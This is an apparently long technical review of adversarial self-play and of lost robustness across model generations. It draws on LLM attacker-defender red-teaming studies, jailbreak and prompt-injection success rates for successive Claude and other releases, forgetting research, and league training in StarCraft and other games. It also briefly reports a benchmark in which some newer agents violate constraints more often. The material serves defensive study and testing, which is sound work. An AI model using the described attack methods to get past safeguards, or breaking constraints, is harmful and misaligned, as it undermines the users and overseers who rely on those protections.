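OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests. It keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so outside researchers can't repeat the main experiments. OpenAI has not published the results of training only the attacker, and it describes the single-defender runs without figures. These gaps matter most for the claim that self-play and a varied set of defenders keep attacks diverse, because that claim depends on comparisons with those runs.

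Paulus and colleagues applied three established attack methods directly to their finished defenders. The methods succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against a Qwen model before it was trained with an attacker, and 7% to 25% of the time afterward. This is only a partial test against new attackers, because the methods adapt their prompts to the defender but do not train a new attacker model against it, whereas the Go researchers did.

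### Smaller contests between language models

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) published another cross-generation table for language models in *DACE*. They trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, rewarded the attacker for using a wider range of strategies, and replayed old attacks to the defender. They tested checkpoints from different rounds against each other on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Later attackers succeeded more often against every defender, and every attacker succeeded less often against later defenders.

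The differences are small, however. Attackers succeeded between 1.56% and 3.44% of the time against defenders from the same round. These percentages fit a test of 320 requests, which would mean 5 to 11 successes, and chance could easily produce that difference. The results also moved in the same direction in every row and column, which is harder to explain by chance, although the cells are not independent because they share models and requests.

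The same study found a different pattern in MAGIC, an earlier method that also trains an attacker and a defender together. The table shows each attacker's average success rate (%) against four language models it had not trained with.

| Attacker | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| After 150 steps | 43.9 | 63.5 |
| After 300 steps | 14.3 | 67.7 |

MAGIC's attacker ended up weaker than the untrained model. Between steps 150 and 300, it got worse against all four of these models, and its success rate against its own training partner fell from 7.7% to 3.8%. This is neither escalation nor cycling, since in a cycle the attacker would have improved against some defenders while getting worse against others.

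Yu and colleagues blame the attacker's narrowing range of strategies. The defender's strength may also have contributed, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets little information about which changes would help and can drift without improving.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, reports a similar imbalance. When the attacker and the defender both started without special training, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. The researchers therefore trained the attacker first, then alternated between training the two models every ten steps. Both models' rewards fluctuated before levelling off after about 500 steps.

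This could mean that the two models had approached an equilibrium, that both were still improving at the same rate, or that the attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack. The attacker ended up relying on a narrow set of approaches. Without a comparison between old and new checkpoints, the rewards are not enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether the earlier ups and downs were part of a cycle. Tests on outside attacks show that the defender improved, and that it became more robust when trained with a larger attacker. HarmBench attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time before training, 8.1% after training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 4.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

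### What would make such a contest cycle

None of these training runs shows a sustained cycle, but three conditions would make one more likely.

Limited capacity forces a defender to give up one defence to gain another. Suppose there are three kinds of attack, X, Y and Z, and the defender can guard against only two at a time. It first guards against X and Y, so the attacker uses Z. The defender learns to stop Z but loses its defence against X, so the attacker goes back to X. The defender recovers that defence and loses the one against Y, and so on. It does best by choosing a pair at random each time, which stops two thirds of attacks. With room for all three defences, it could stop every attack and the cycle would end. D9 could still beat all of A0 to A8, so the Go program had not reached such a limit after nine rounds.

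A defence with harmful side effects can produce a cycle even when the model has ample capacity. Suppose that guarding against an attack makes a model wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests, and that one successful attack does as much harm as 20 wrong refusals. The guard then prevents more harm than it causes only if more than about one request in 2,000 is an attack of this kind. While the guard is in place, attackers have little reason to use the attack, so it becomes rare. A developer who trains the next model on current traffic will then find that the guard causes more harm than it prevents. If training removes the guard, attackers have reason to use the attack again.

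Some defences make models answer fewer harmless requests. In the experiments of Bullwinkel and colleagues, the original model answered 99.2% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but only 88.8% after training with the larger attacker. OpenAI, however, reports that GPT-5.6 became more robust without losing capabilities or refusing more legitimate requests. Developers can also keep old attacks in the training data after those attacks become rare, so that training still rewards defending against them.

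A defender with a short memory of opponents can lose a defence it could easily keep, because nothing in its current training data rewards keeping it. This fits the Core War results of Kumar and colleagues, in which a longer memory left far fewer rock-paper-scissors trios. As the list of past champions grows, each new one also makes up a smaller share of the opponents, so the challenge changes less from round to round. The defenders in the nine Go rounds and in DACE both had such a memory. Wallace and colleagues describe no replay of old attacks in the experiment behind their checkpoint comparison, so escalation may not always require it.

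Even under these conditions, an attacker will return to an old attack only if that is easier than finding a new one. In Go, attackers could always find another version of the ring attack, so they could keep winning without reusing old ones. Cycling would become more likely in a longer contest if new attacks became scarce while defenders were still losing their defences against old ones.

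## How later generations lose earlier robustness

If a new defender fails against an attack that an older one stopped, the remedy depends on why the defence disappeared.

Later training can overwrite a defence because a neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Teaching the model something new changes those weights, and a defence that relied on them can stop working even if the new training didn't reward its loss. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which compares the security of code written by successive language models, cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, more for some kinds of harm than for others. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that training for one narrow task may change what a model refuses on other tasks.

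A defence can be lost through disuse once attackers give up the attack it blocks. Training then stops rewarding the defence and may remove it if it makes the model worse in other ways. Even a defence without this drawback can gradually disappear, because nothing corrects small changes that weaken it.

A third possible cause is that the strategy that wins now is vulnerable to an old one. For example, a model that always obeys the developer over the user resists attacks by users but is exposed to anyone who can tamper with the developer's instructions. A model that always obeys the user over the developer is instead exposed to attacks by users.

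### Tests that tell the causes apart

In the first section's forgetting example, D2 stopped 80% of A1's attacks and D4 stopped only 20%. A full cross-generation table reveals such a loss and gives a clue to its cause. If old defenders stop the newest attackers, the strategies may conflict, but the attackers may also have gone back to an attack that the newer defenders forgot. Further training is more informative. These are the results to expect from each cause:

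| Test | Overwriting | Disuse | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train D2 further against opponents it already beats, without the old attack | defence stays | defence fades | defence stays until the strategy changes |
| Repeat the training from D2 to D4, replaying ordinary old text | defence mostly stays | defence fades | defence disappears when the strategy changes |
| Repeat it, replaying the old attack | defence stays | defence stays | defence stays, but newer defences suffer |
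| Retrain D4 briefly on the old attack | defence returns | defence returns | defence returns, but newer defences suffer |

Replaying ordinary text discourages changes to the model's existing behaviour, but it does not reward keeping a defence that has drawbacks. It is also an imperfect test of whether a defence remains, because ordinary text may not trigger one that appears only under attack.

A model with no spare capacity will give the same results as a model whose defences conflict, since either can regain one defence only by giving up another. Repeating the test with a larger model can show which problem is present, because extra capacity lets a model hold more defences but doesn't resolve a conflict between them.

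Chance differences between training runs can also look like forgetting if the new model is trained separately and not from its predecessor's weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which prompts broke each model. The similarity score was about 0.8 for separate runs of the same recipe. Changing the safety data used in fine-tuning, with the run held fixed, lowered it to 0.56. A new release may therefore fail on a particular old prompt even though nothing overwrote a defence. The safety data result comes from one recipe, three base models and one alternative dataset, but it suggests that a developer should first measure how much two runs of the same recipe differ.

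### What post-training makes models forget

The most detailed measurements of forgetting in language models mainly concern general knowledge. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested about 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared each model before and after a stage of post-training, the training that follows pretraining on large amounts of text.

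Researchers counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. An average score can hide these losses. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before the stage. Afterward, it gets ten of those 70 wrong but answers ten others correctly for the first time. Its score is still 70, although it has lost a seventh of its original correct answers.

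Some of the losses come from lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that gets 30 of 100 wrong has probably guessed about ten others correctly. If a later version guesses again and is still 70% accurate, Harmon and colleagues expect three of those ten answers to become wrong. They subtract these three from the observed losses, so if ten correct answers were lost, they count seven as forgetting. They make the same correction to the gains.

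The table gives the range across models in each group, as percentages of all questions. A base model is one that has not been trained to follow instructions.

| Training stage | Models | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 5 | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
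| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

The models generated their answers with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed without any training. INTELLECT-2, which had the lowest figure, gives a rough idea of how many. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues think its training barely changed it. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the larger losses, though it could be greater in less accurate models.

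The 12 instruction-tuned models that went through reasoning training lost between 0.9% and 19.5% of the questions on safety and truthfulness. OpenMath2, a model specialised in mathematics, lost the most and gained only 4.0%. These questions cover moral judgement, law, business ethics, common misconceptions and knowledge of safety, but none of them tests whether a model withstands an attack.

Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the required format. Models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, where the scoring software couldn't find them. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed much of the problem in models with further pretraining on code. Changing the prompt is therefore an easy test to run before any retraining. But a safety defence that works only with a special prompt doesn't help when users leave that prompt out.

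Harmon and colleagues also tried to recover lost abilities by averaging the weights of the models from before and after training. This did not reliably help, and in one case the combined model repeated words without reaching an answer.

### Collapse without a new task or opponent

A model can also get worse at a task while it is still being trained on it. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models to write programs for competition problems. Each model generated solutions, a grader ran them, and reinforcement learning made the successful ones more likely. In one 200-step run, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and then fell almost to zero.

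Lin attributes the loss of robustness to over-optimization, in which training first strengthens useful habits and then narrows the model to fragile patterns that happened to earn rewards. A new skill did not displace an old one, since neither the task nor the reward changed.

That run used a single random seed. Lin also trained the same model in ten successive blocks of 20 steps, with five seeds. Within a block, the success rate peaked at 34% on average and ended at 17%. Part of this gap is probably noise, because the highest of 20 noisy scores will usually exceed the last one even if the model isn't getting worse. The drop from the untrained model's 25% to an average of 11.8% after all ten blocks is stronger evidence of decline. Stopping each block soon after its peak raised the final average to 22.2%, and a different reinforcement learning rule raised it to 20.7%.

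Lin started new 20-step runs from saved checkpoints, a form of brief retraining. The success rate rose from 63% to 81% in the run from step 50 but fell from 41% to zero in the run from step 150, and Lin concludes that the collapsed model could not recover. But the new run used the same training method that had caused the collapse, so it can't show whether the model had lost the ability. Training on known correct programs would be a better test. Scores from single steps are also unreliable. In another run, the model scored 6% at the end of one block and 63% at the start of the next, which began from the same checkpoint.

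These experiments measure coding ability, not safety. They also raise the possibility that, across successive generations, an old checkpoint could beat the latest one at the task both trained on. Penalties for moving away from a reference policy did not prevent the collapse. Lin suggests that the penalties made it worse by tying each new block to an already damaged model.

### Replay of a model's own text

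Replay brings old material back into training. By contrast, the penalty in preference optimization usually compares the model with the reference policy on current training prompts, so it may do little to preserve behaviour that those prompts don't bring out.

Developers who lack the old data can use the model to generate replacements, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They taught a model with 2 million parameters to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Learning each new task wiped out the earlier skills. They then repeated the sequence, but before each new task they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the old tasks. With these examples mixed into its training, the model kept all its earlier skills.

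A larger experiment used the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model only the marker that opens a text, and it generated passages resembling its pretraining data. They then taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising changes in its predictions on those passages. The penalty almost eliminated the loss of performance on three tests of science and general knowledge.

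Replay could not make up for a lack of capacity. A small model trained on 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but a model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Even with replay, a small defender with long training might therefore have to give up an old defence to learn a new one.

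Marek and colleagues measured only general ability, mostly in models with at most 46 million parameters. It is uncertain whether self-generated text would also preserve robustness, because ordinary text rarely contains attacks. A more direct method would be to store old attacks with the old model's safe responses and train each new model on both. Similarly, the Go defenders that kept their old defences had practised against old attackers.

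### Releases that did worse than their predecessors

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model as "somewhat less robust" than Opus 4.7 in several tests of AI agents, including tests of prompt injection. Opus 4.8 was better at refusing malicious requests, and Anthropic reports that the safeguards around the model close the gap in practice.

Han Heloir Yan, in *Claude Opus 4.8 Is Not Safer Than 4.7. Its Harness Is*, cites the card's figures for a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. With 100 attempts, attackers found a working injection 6.0% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Heloir Yan adds that developers who use the model through Anthropic's API don't automatically get the detectors that compensate for the higher rate.

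The next generation regained robustness. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5.

Anthropic's summary gives no reason why Opus 4.8 became less robust, and outsiders can't retrain the model to find out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suggests that Anthropic removed training on adversarial situations because it encouraged dishonesty. If so, the loss would be close to disuse, since training no longer exercised the defence.

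In a study of later Claude models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) also found that attack success rates did not fall with each release. Two kinds of automated attack succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Each model faced the same 7,826 harmful requests, and the same five models judged the responses. But Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which could explain part of the increase.

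Newer agents can also be more likely to break rules even when no attacker is involved. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model violated constraints less often in five families and more often in four. The increases were clearest for Grok, at 22.8 percentage points, and GPT, at 14.9 points, both with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero.

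Newer models tend to be more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that attack success rates generally fell in newer models. But *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found almost no change between Claude Sonnet 3.5 (10.7%) and Sonnet 4.5 (11.3%).

*JailMeter* also found that small models sometimes resisted attacks only because they couldn't follow the attacks' complicated instructions. A more capable successor might resist fewer attacks without having lost any defence, because the older model's failure to carry out the request had counted as robustness.

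None of these results establishes a strategy cycle among released models. A rise and fall in robustness to one set of attacks could come from any of the causes above, a change in the attacker, or differences between training runs.

### How a chain of wins can hide a loss

Developers often compare a release with the one before it. In 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.1 as an incremental update and ran a shortened set of safety tests to check that its risks were consistent with those of Opus 4. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine AI providers published safety comparisons between successive versions.

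Such comparisons can miss an old attack if developers replace their tests as attacks go out of date. The invented numbers below are the percentages of attacks that each of three releases stops.

| | X (oldest attack) | Y | Z (newest attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 95 | 40 | 30 |
| Release 2 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Release 3 | 40 | 92 | 90 |

Suppose the developers test Release 2 on attacks X and Y. Release 2 passes because it stops 80% of attacks on average, compared with 67.5% for Release 1. By the time of Release 3, X seems obsolete, so they test on Y and Z. Release 3 also passes, stopping 91% compared with 65% for Release 2. But attackers who still use X now succeed 60% of the time, up from 5% against Release 1.

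Even if the developers tested on all three attacks every time, they would have to look at X separately to see the loss, because the average rises from 55% to 67% and then 74%.

Random error can also hide a loss of robustness, because "not significantly worse" is not a transitive relation. Suppose three successive releases each face 1,000 attacks, which succeed 3.0% of the time against the first, 4.2% against the second and 5.4% against the third. Neither increase is significant at the 5% level, but the difference between the first and third releases is. A developer who compares each release only with the one before it could approve every release while robustness steadily declines.

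Outsiders can't always use published figures to compare models across several generations. VentureBeat noted that Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave safety improvements relative to earlier models but no absolute success rates for prompt injection. Users may also change models without deciding to. *Silent Updates* points out that some model names on Google's cloud service always refer to the latest stable version, so a program can start using a new model before the program's owner has tested that model.

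### Testing against ancestors

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to test simulated animals that evolved to chase or evade one another. They pitted current individuals against ancestral opponents (CIAO), meaning opponents from earlier generations, and plotted the results. DeepMind later used a related measure to track forgetting in AlphaStar.

The simplest test for lost robustness in language models is to run every new release on a fixed set of old attack prompts. Stored attacker models make a harder test because they can write new prompts for each model they attack. Older models should face the same attacks, since a failure by the latest model counts as lost robustness only if an earlier model resisted the attack.

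In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, the gap between how often generated code worked and how often it was secure widened in the middle generation of three model families, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, before narrowing in the newest. Testing only the first and latest generations isn't enough, because here it would have shown only improvement. The widening appeared when each model had 50 tries at a task but not when it had one.

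A frozen test set becomes less informative once developers train on it, whether deliberately or because its prompts have spread into their training data. The review *SoK* (2026) found recent models much more robust than earlier ones, and ran two further experiments to address whether the recent models had seen the HarmBench requests in training. Developers can check for this problem by writing new variants of each old attack. If a model stops 99% of the original prompts but only 70% of the variants, it has overfitted to the test set.

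Even an uncontaminated test set can become too easy. In Franco's study, fixed prompt templates succeeded in less than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts against both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The strongest attack that adapted to the models' replies succeeded for 8.5% of harmful requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. A developer who used only the fixed templates would have concluded that both models were almost fully robust.

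Ancestor tests are therefore better at finding lost defences than at proving robustness. Developers can keep some old attacks out of training and replace any that leak. They can also train new attackers against each release, which is how the Go researchers found weaknesses in a defender that had beaten its old opponents.

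## Opponent pools, leagues and population-based training

Testing a model against its earlier versions shows which abilities it has lost, and training it against them rewards it for keeping those abilities. The simplest method is to save old checkpoints and draw some of the training opponents from them. More elaborate methods choose opponents by difficulty, or train extra agents only to find the model's weaknesses.

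### A window of past selves

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), simulated robots learned to beat each other in contests such as reaching a goal first. When each robot always faced the latest version of its opponent, one got ahead early and the other never caught up. Using a random old version of the opponent in each game made training more stable and the robots more robust.

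OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the past versions were included to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent that plays only against its latest version forgets how to play against other opponents, because beating that version takes only a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI gave each past version a quality score q and sampled past versions with probability proportional to e^q. A past version kept its score when it beat the current agent, so opponents that could still win continued to appear in training.

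Kumar and colleagues varied the number of past opponents in their Core War experiments. Their method, Digital Red Queen, evolves one new champion program per round. A language model writes and modifies candidate programs, which compete with earlier champions in a shared simulated memory. A candidate scores more the longer it survives and the fewer rivals survive with it. The search keeps the best program found for each combination of parallel thread count and memory use, so an unusual program can remain long enough to be developed into a better one. The language model is never trained, so the successive generations are programs.

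Lengthening the history from one champion to ten produced the 77% fall in rock-paper-scissors trios mentioned earlier. Cycling was unusually easy with a short history because Kumar and colleagues started each round's search from all the earlier champions, including those no longer used as opponents. An old program that happened to beat the latest champion could therefore return at once.

They also found that champions from 96 runs with different starting programs became more alike in behaviour over the rounds, though their code stayed as varied as before. They described each champion's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written programs. The convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. According to their fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

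Kumar and colleagues call this convergence largely unexpected. It is less surprising given that self-play, as *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes, looks for the most robust solution, not for every way to beat a given opponent. If one general-purpose behaviour is the most robust, runs with different starting points should all converge on it.

### Choosing opponents by difficulty

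Fictitious self-play applies fictitious play to trained agents by drawing opponents equally from all past versions. As the pool grows, more and more games go to opponents that the agent beats almost every time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced prioritized fictitious self-play to avoid this waste. Agent A meets a frozen opponent B with probability

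f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. They used two versions of f. The first, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, favours the hardest opponents, more strongly the larger p is. The second, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near the agent's own level.

In the example below, A has three possible opponents and p is 2.

| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | Hardest first | Near A's level |
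|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33.3% | 0.4% | 10.2% |
| 70% | 33.3% | 15.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 84.1% | 44.9% |

The difference matters most when a single opponent in a large pool exploits a weakness. Suppose A wins 99% of its games against 99 opponents and 10% against the hundredth. Its average win rate is 98%. With equal shares, A plays only 1% of its games against the opponent that beats it, compared with 99% under the hardest-first rule. Training under that rule approximates improving A's worst result, whereas equal shares improve its average.

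Focusing on the hardest opponents can also waste games, because an agent that always loses learns little. The StarCraft researchers therefore used the second rule for struggling agents. Prioritized fictitious self-play has since spread beyond video games. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the solution to the games wasted in fictitious self-play.

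### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, described a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), that uses the payoff matrix to decide what to train against:

1. Start with a small set of policies for each player and play them against each other to fill in a payoff matrix.
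2. Calculate a mixture of policies for each player from the matrix.
3. Hold the mixtures fixed and use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from them. This step is the "response oracle", because it returns an approximate best response.
4. Add the new policies to the set, play the missing matches and return to step 2.

The method's behaviour depends on the rule in step 2. If the mixture is always the latest policy, the method is iterated best response, which cycles from G1 to G2 to G3 and back to G1. If the mixture weights all the policies equally, the method is fictitious play. If the mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the matrix, the method is an older one called double oracle.

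In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle might start with only rock. The best response is paper, which is added to the matrix. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so the next policy is scissors. Once all three are in the matrix, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No strategy beats that mix, so the method can stop. This is the method's worst case, because it has to find every strategy in the game before it stops.

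The latest policy in this example, scissors, is no better than rock. The method's output is the mixture of all three policies, so a developer who deployed only the newest one would gain nothing from the other two.

Lanctot and colleagues objected that fictitious play doesn't use the results in the matrix, and that double oracle doesn't train a new policy against those outside the equilibrium, so the new policy may do badly against them. When double oracle trained scissors, for example, it gave no weight to rock, which beats scissors. As a compromise, the researchers gave every policy in the set a minimum probability.

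They tested a faster variant in laser tag, a game in which two agents score by hitting each other with light beams. The variant trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, each against a mixture of policies from its own and lower levels. The table shows the percentage by which the two agents' combined score fell when they came from separate runs instead of having trained together.

| Map | Agents that learned independently | Mixture of ten levels | Highest level only |
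|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34.2 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Small 3 | 62.5 | 8.2 | 27.0 |
| Small 4 | 71.7 | 15.0 | 11.8 |

Agents that learned independently, each treating the other as part of its environment, overfitted to their training partners. Training against a mixture of policies removed most of the resulting loss in performance. On two of the three maps, deploying the mixture worked better than deploying only the top policy.

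The results in a small poker game were less one-sided. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of a neural-network version of fictitious self-play, but it later levelled off, and fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. However, PSRO won more from a fixed set of opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO traded some precision in approaching equilibrium for the ability to exploit weaker players.

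PSRO takes a lot of computation because each new policy has to be trained, often from scratch, and then tested against the existing ones. With n players and K policies each, the payoff matrix has K^n entries, so four players with ten policies each need 10,000. With two players, a set of 100 models has 4,950 pairs. Detecting a 60% win rate takes roughly 200 games per pair, so filling the matrix takes 990,000 games. Researchers are still working to reduce this computation, as the titles of *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) indicate.

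### Population-based training

Population-based training is a way to tune the hyperparameters of a training run, and it does not require opponents. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*.

Population-based training trains several models at the same time with different settings and periodically ranks them by a score such as average reward. In one version, the method replaces the weights and settings of each model in the bottom 20% with those of a random model in the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and continues training. The settings can therefore change during the run, unlike in a search for one fixed set of values.

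Population-based training improved machine translation, where models do not play against each other. It also raised the average score of agents on a set of 3D tasks from 93% to 106% of human performance. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

Population-based training is greedy because it copies the models that currently score best. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training and lower it later. A greedy method can miss such a schedule and end with a worse model.

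Population-based training also overwrites losing models, whereas a pool of opponents keeps them so that later models must still beat them. If population-based training ranks models by their results against each other, strategies in a cycle can therefore die out, as in the small populations described earlier.

DeepMind combined population-based training with a pool of opponents in Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena in which two teams try to take each other's flags. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents that served as one another's teammates and opponents. Matchmaking favoured agents with similar Elo ratings, so that each game's result was uncertain enough to learn from. Population-based training replaced weak agents with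 copies of better ones, then changed the copies' settings and the rewards they gave themselves for events such as capturing a flag.

This pool contained only current agents, so they did not have to keep beating strategies that had died out. Matching by Elo rating also does not account for cycles.

The agents nevertheless proved hard to exploit. Two professional game testers practised for 12 hours against a fixed pair of agents and still won only 25% of games, with 6% drawn. Such practice is a more demanding test of the agents than single games against strangers. Speed may explain part of the result. The agents reacted to an opponent coming into view in 258 milliseconds, while people took 559, so the testers may have found weaknesses that they were too slow to use.

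### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in this game. Training concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve, so the others look weaker than they are and the agent abandons them.

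DeepMind's solution was a league in which only some agents are trained to beat everyone. The others, called exploiters, are trained to find flaws, which helps the first group improve. All the agents started from models trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. DeepMind trained 12 agents in the league and regularly added frozen copies of them as new players.

| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
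|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 50% all frozen players; 35% current main agents; 15% old main agents they now lose to and past main exploiters | current main agents, with some games against older ones while the exploiter is weak | all frozen players |
| When they add a frozen copy | every 2 billion steps | on beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | on beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
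| Chance of a reset after adding a copy | none | 100% | 25% |

Prioritized fictitious self-play selects opponents from the frozen players. If the main agents have no old opponents to catch up with, the 15% goes to self-play.

Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that the main agents cannot stop. A frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league, and the main agents play it often because they lose to it. As they learn to stop the attack, the copy's share of games falls almost to zero. The league keeps re-estimating all the win rates, partly with extra games played only to measure them, so if a main agent later forgets its defence, the copy's share rises again. This amounts to an ancestor test that runs throughout training and corrects the lost skills it finds.

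The exploiter goes back to imitating humans and has to find a new weakness. It doesn't have to play well in general, because a strategy that loses to most of the league is still useful if it beats the main agents.

Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the method's components in a smaller setting, with one map, only Protoss agents and up to 10 billion training steps. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, using only main agents. The last column shows each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that did best against it, averaged over training.

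| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritized fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent that typically lost more than half its games to one of its earlier versions. Its Elo rating, only 21 points below the best, didn't reflect this weakness. Fictitious self-play preserved old abilities but learned slowly. A mixture of the two methods produced a strong agent that kept its old abilities.

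Adding exploiters improved the results further. Relative population performance, in the last column, is the expected result when two leagues compete and each side plays the mixture of its agents that is hardest to exploit.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

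Part of the Elo gain may come from the test opponents, which were 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, plus the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters from the full league. An agent that trained with league exploiters had already practised against one of these types of opponent. Exploiters also need training steps of their own, and the paper does not make clear whether the limit of 10 billion steps applies to each agent or to the whole league.

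Human data made a larger difference than the exploiters did. An agent trained without human data reached an Elo of 149. Starting from the imitation model raised this to 1,020, a penalty for moving away from that model raised it to 1,400, and rewards for following openings from human games raised it to 1,540. The agents in the league therefore did not have to discover or preserve all their strategies through competition.

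### The evidence against cycling

At each point in the 44 days, the researchers calculated a Nash equilibrium over all the players created so far. Most of the weight was on recent players. One main agent frozen on day 20, for example, was part of the equilibrium for five days and then dropped out as newer agents dominated it. If the main agents had been cycling, older players would have stayed in the equilibrium or returned to it, because they would have beaten some of the newer ones.

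They also counted cyclic trios, in which each agent won at least 70% of its games against the next. About 3 million of these included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. These counts exaggerate the contrast because many more of the possible trios include an exploiter. With about 260 main agents among 900 players, roughly 2.5% of possible trios with an exploiter were cyclic, compared with 0.007% of those without one, which is still a rate more than 300 times lower.

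Chance is unlikely to have produced many of these cycles. The analysis used about 130 million games, or around 320 per pair if spread evenly, and an even match would almost never produce a 70% win rate over that many games.

This is good evidence that the main agents did not cycle, even though StarCraft contains an enormous number of cycles. But the tests cover only strategies that the league found, so the researchers also tested the main agents against the 17 human-style agents, which the league never trained against. The main agents beat more of them as training went on.

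The main exploiters got weaker over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, saw a similar decline in their own copy of the method but argue that the exploiters had lost the ability to find weaknesses that were still there. Win rates within the league can't show which explanation is right, since the exploiters would lose under either one, so the main agents have to be tested against a better exploiter.

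### Why ladder games were not an exploitability test

AlphaStar played on the ranked ladder of Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final agents won 61 of 90 games and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. The account was anonymous and the service chose the opponents, so a player who noticed a weakness had little chance to try it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure AlphaStar's "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

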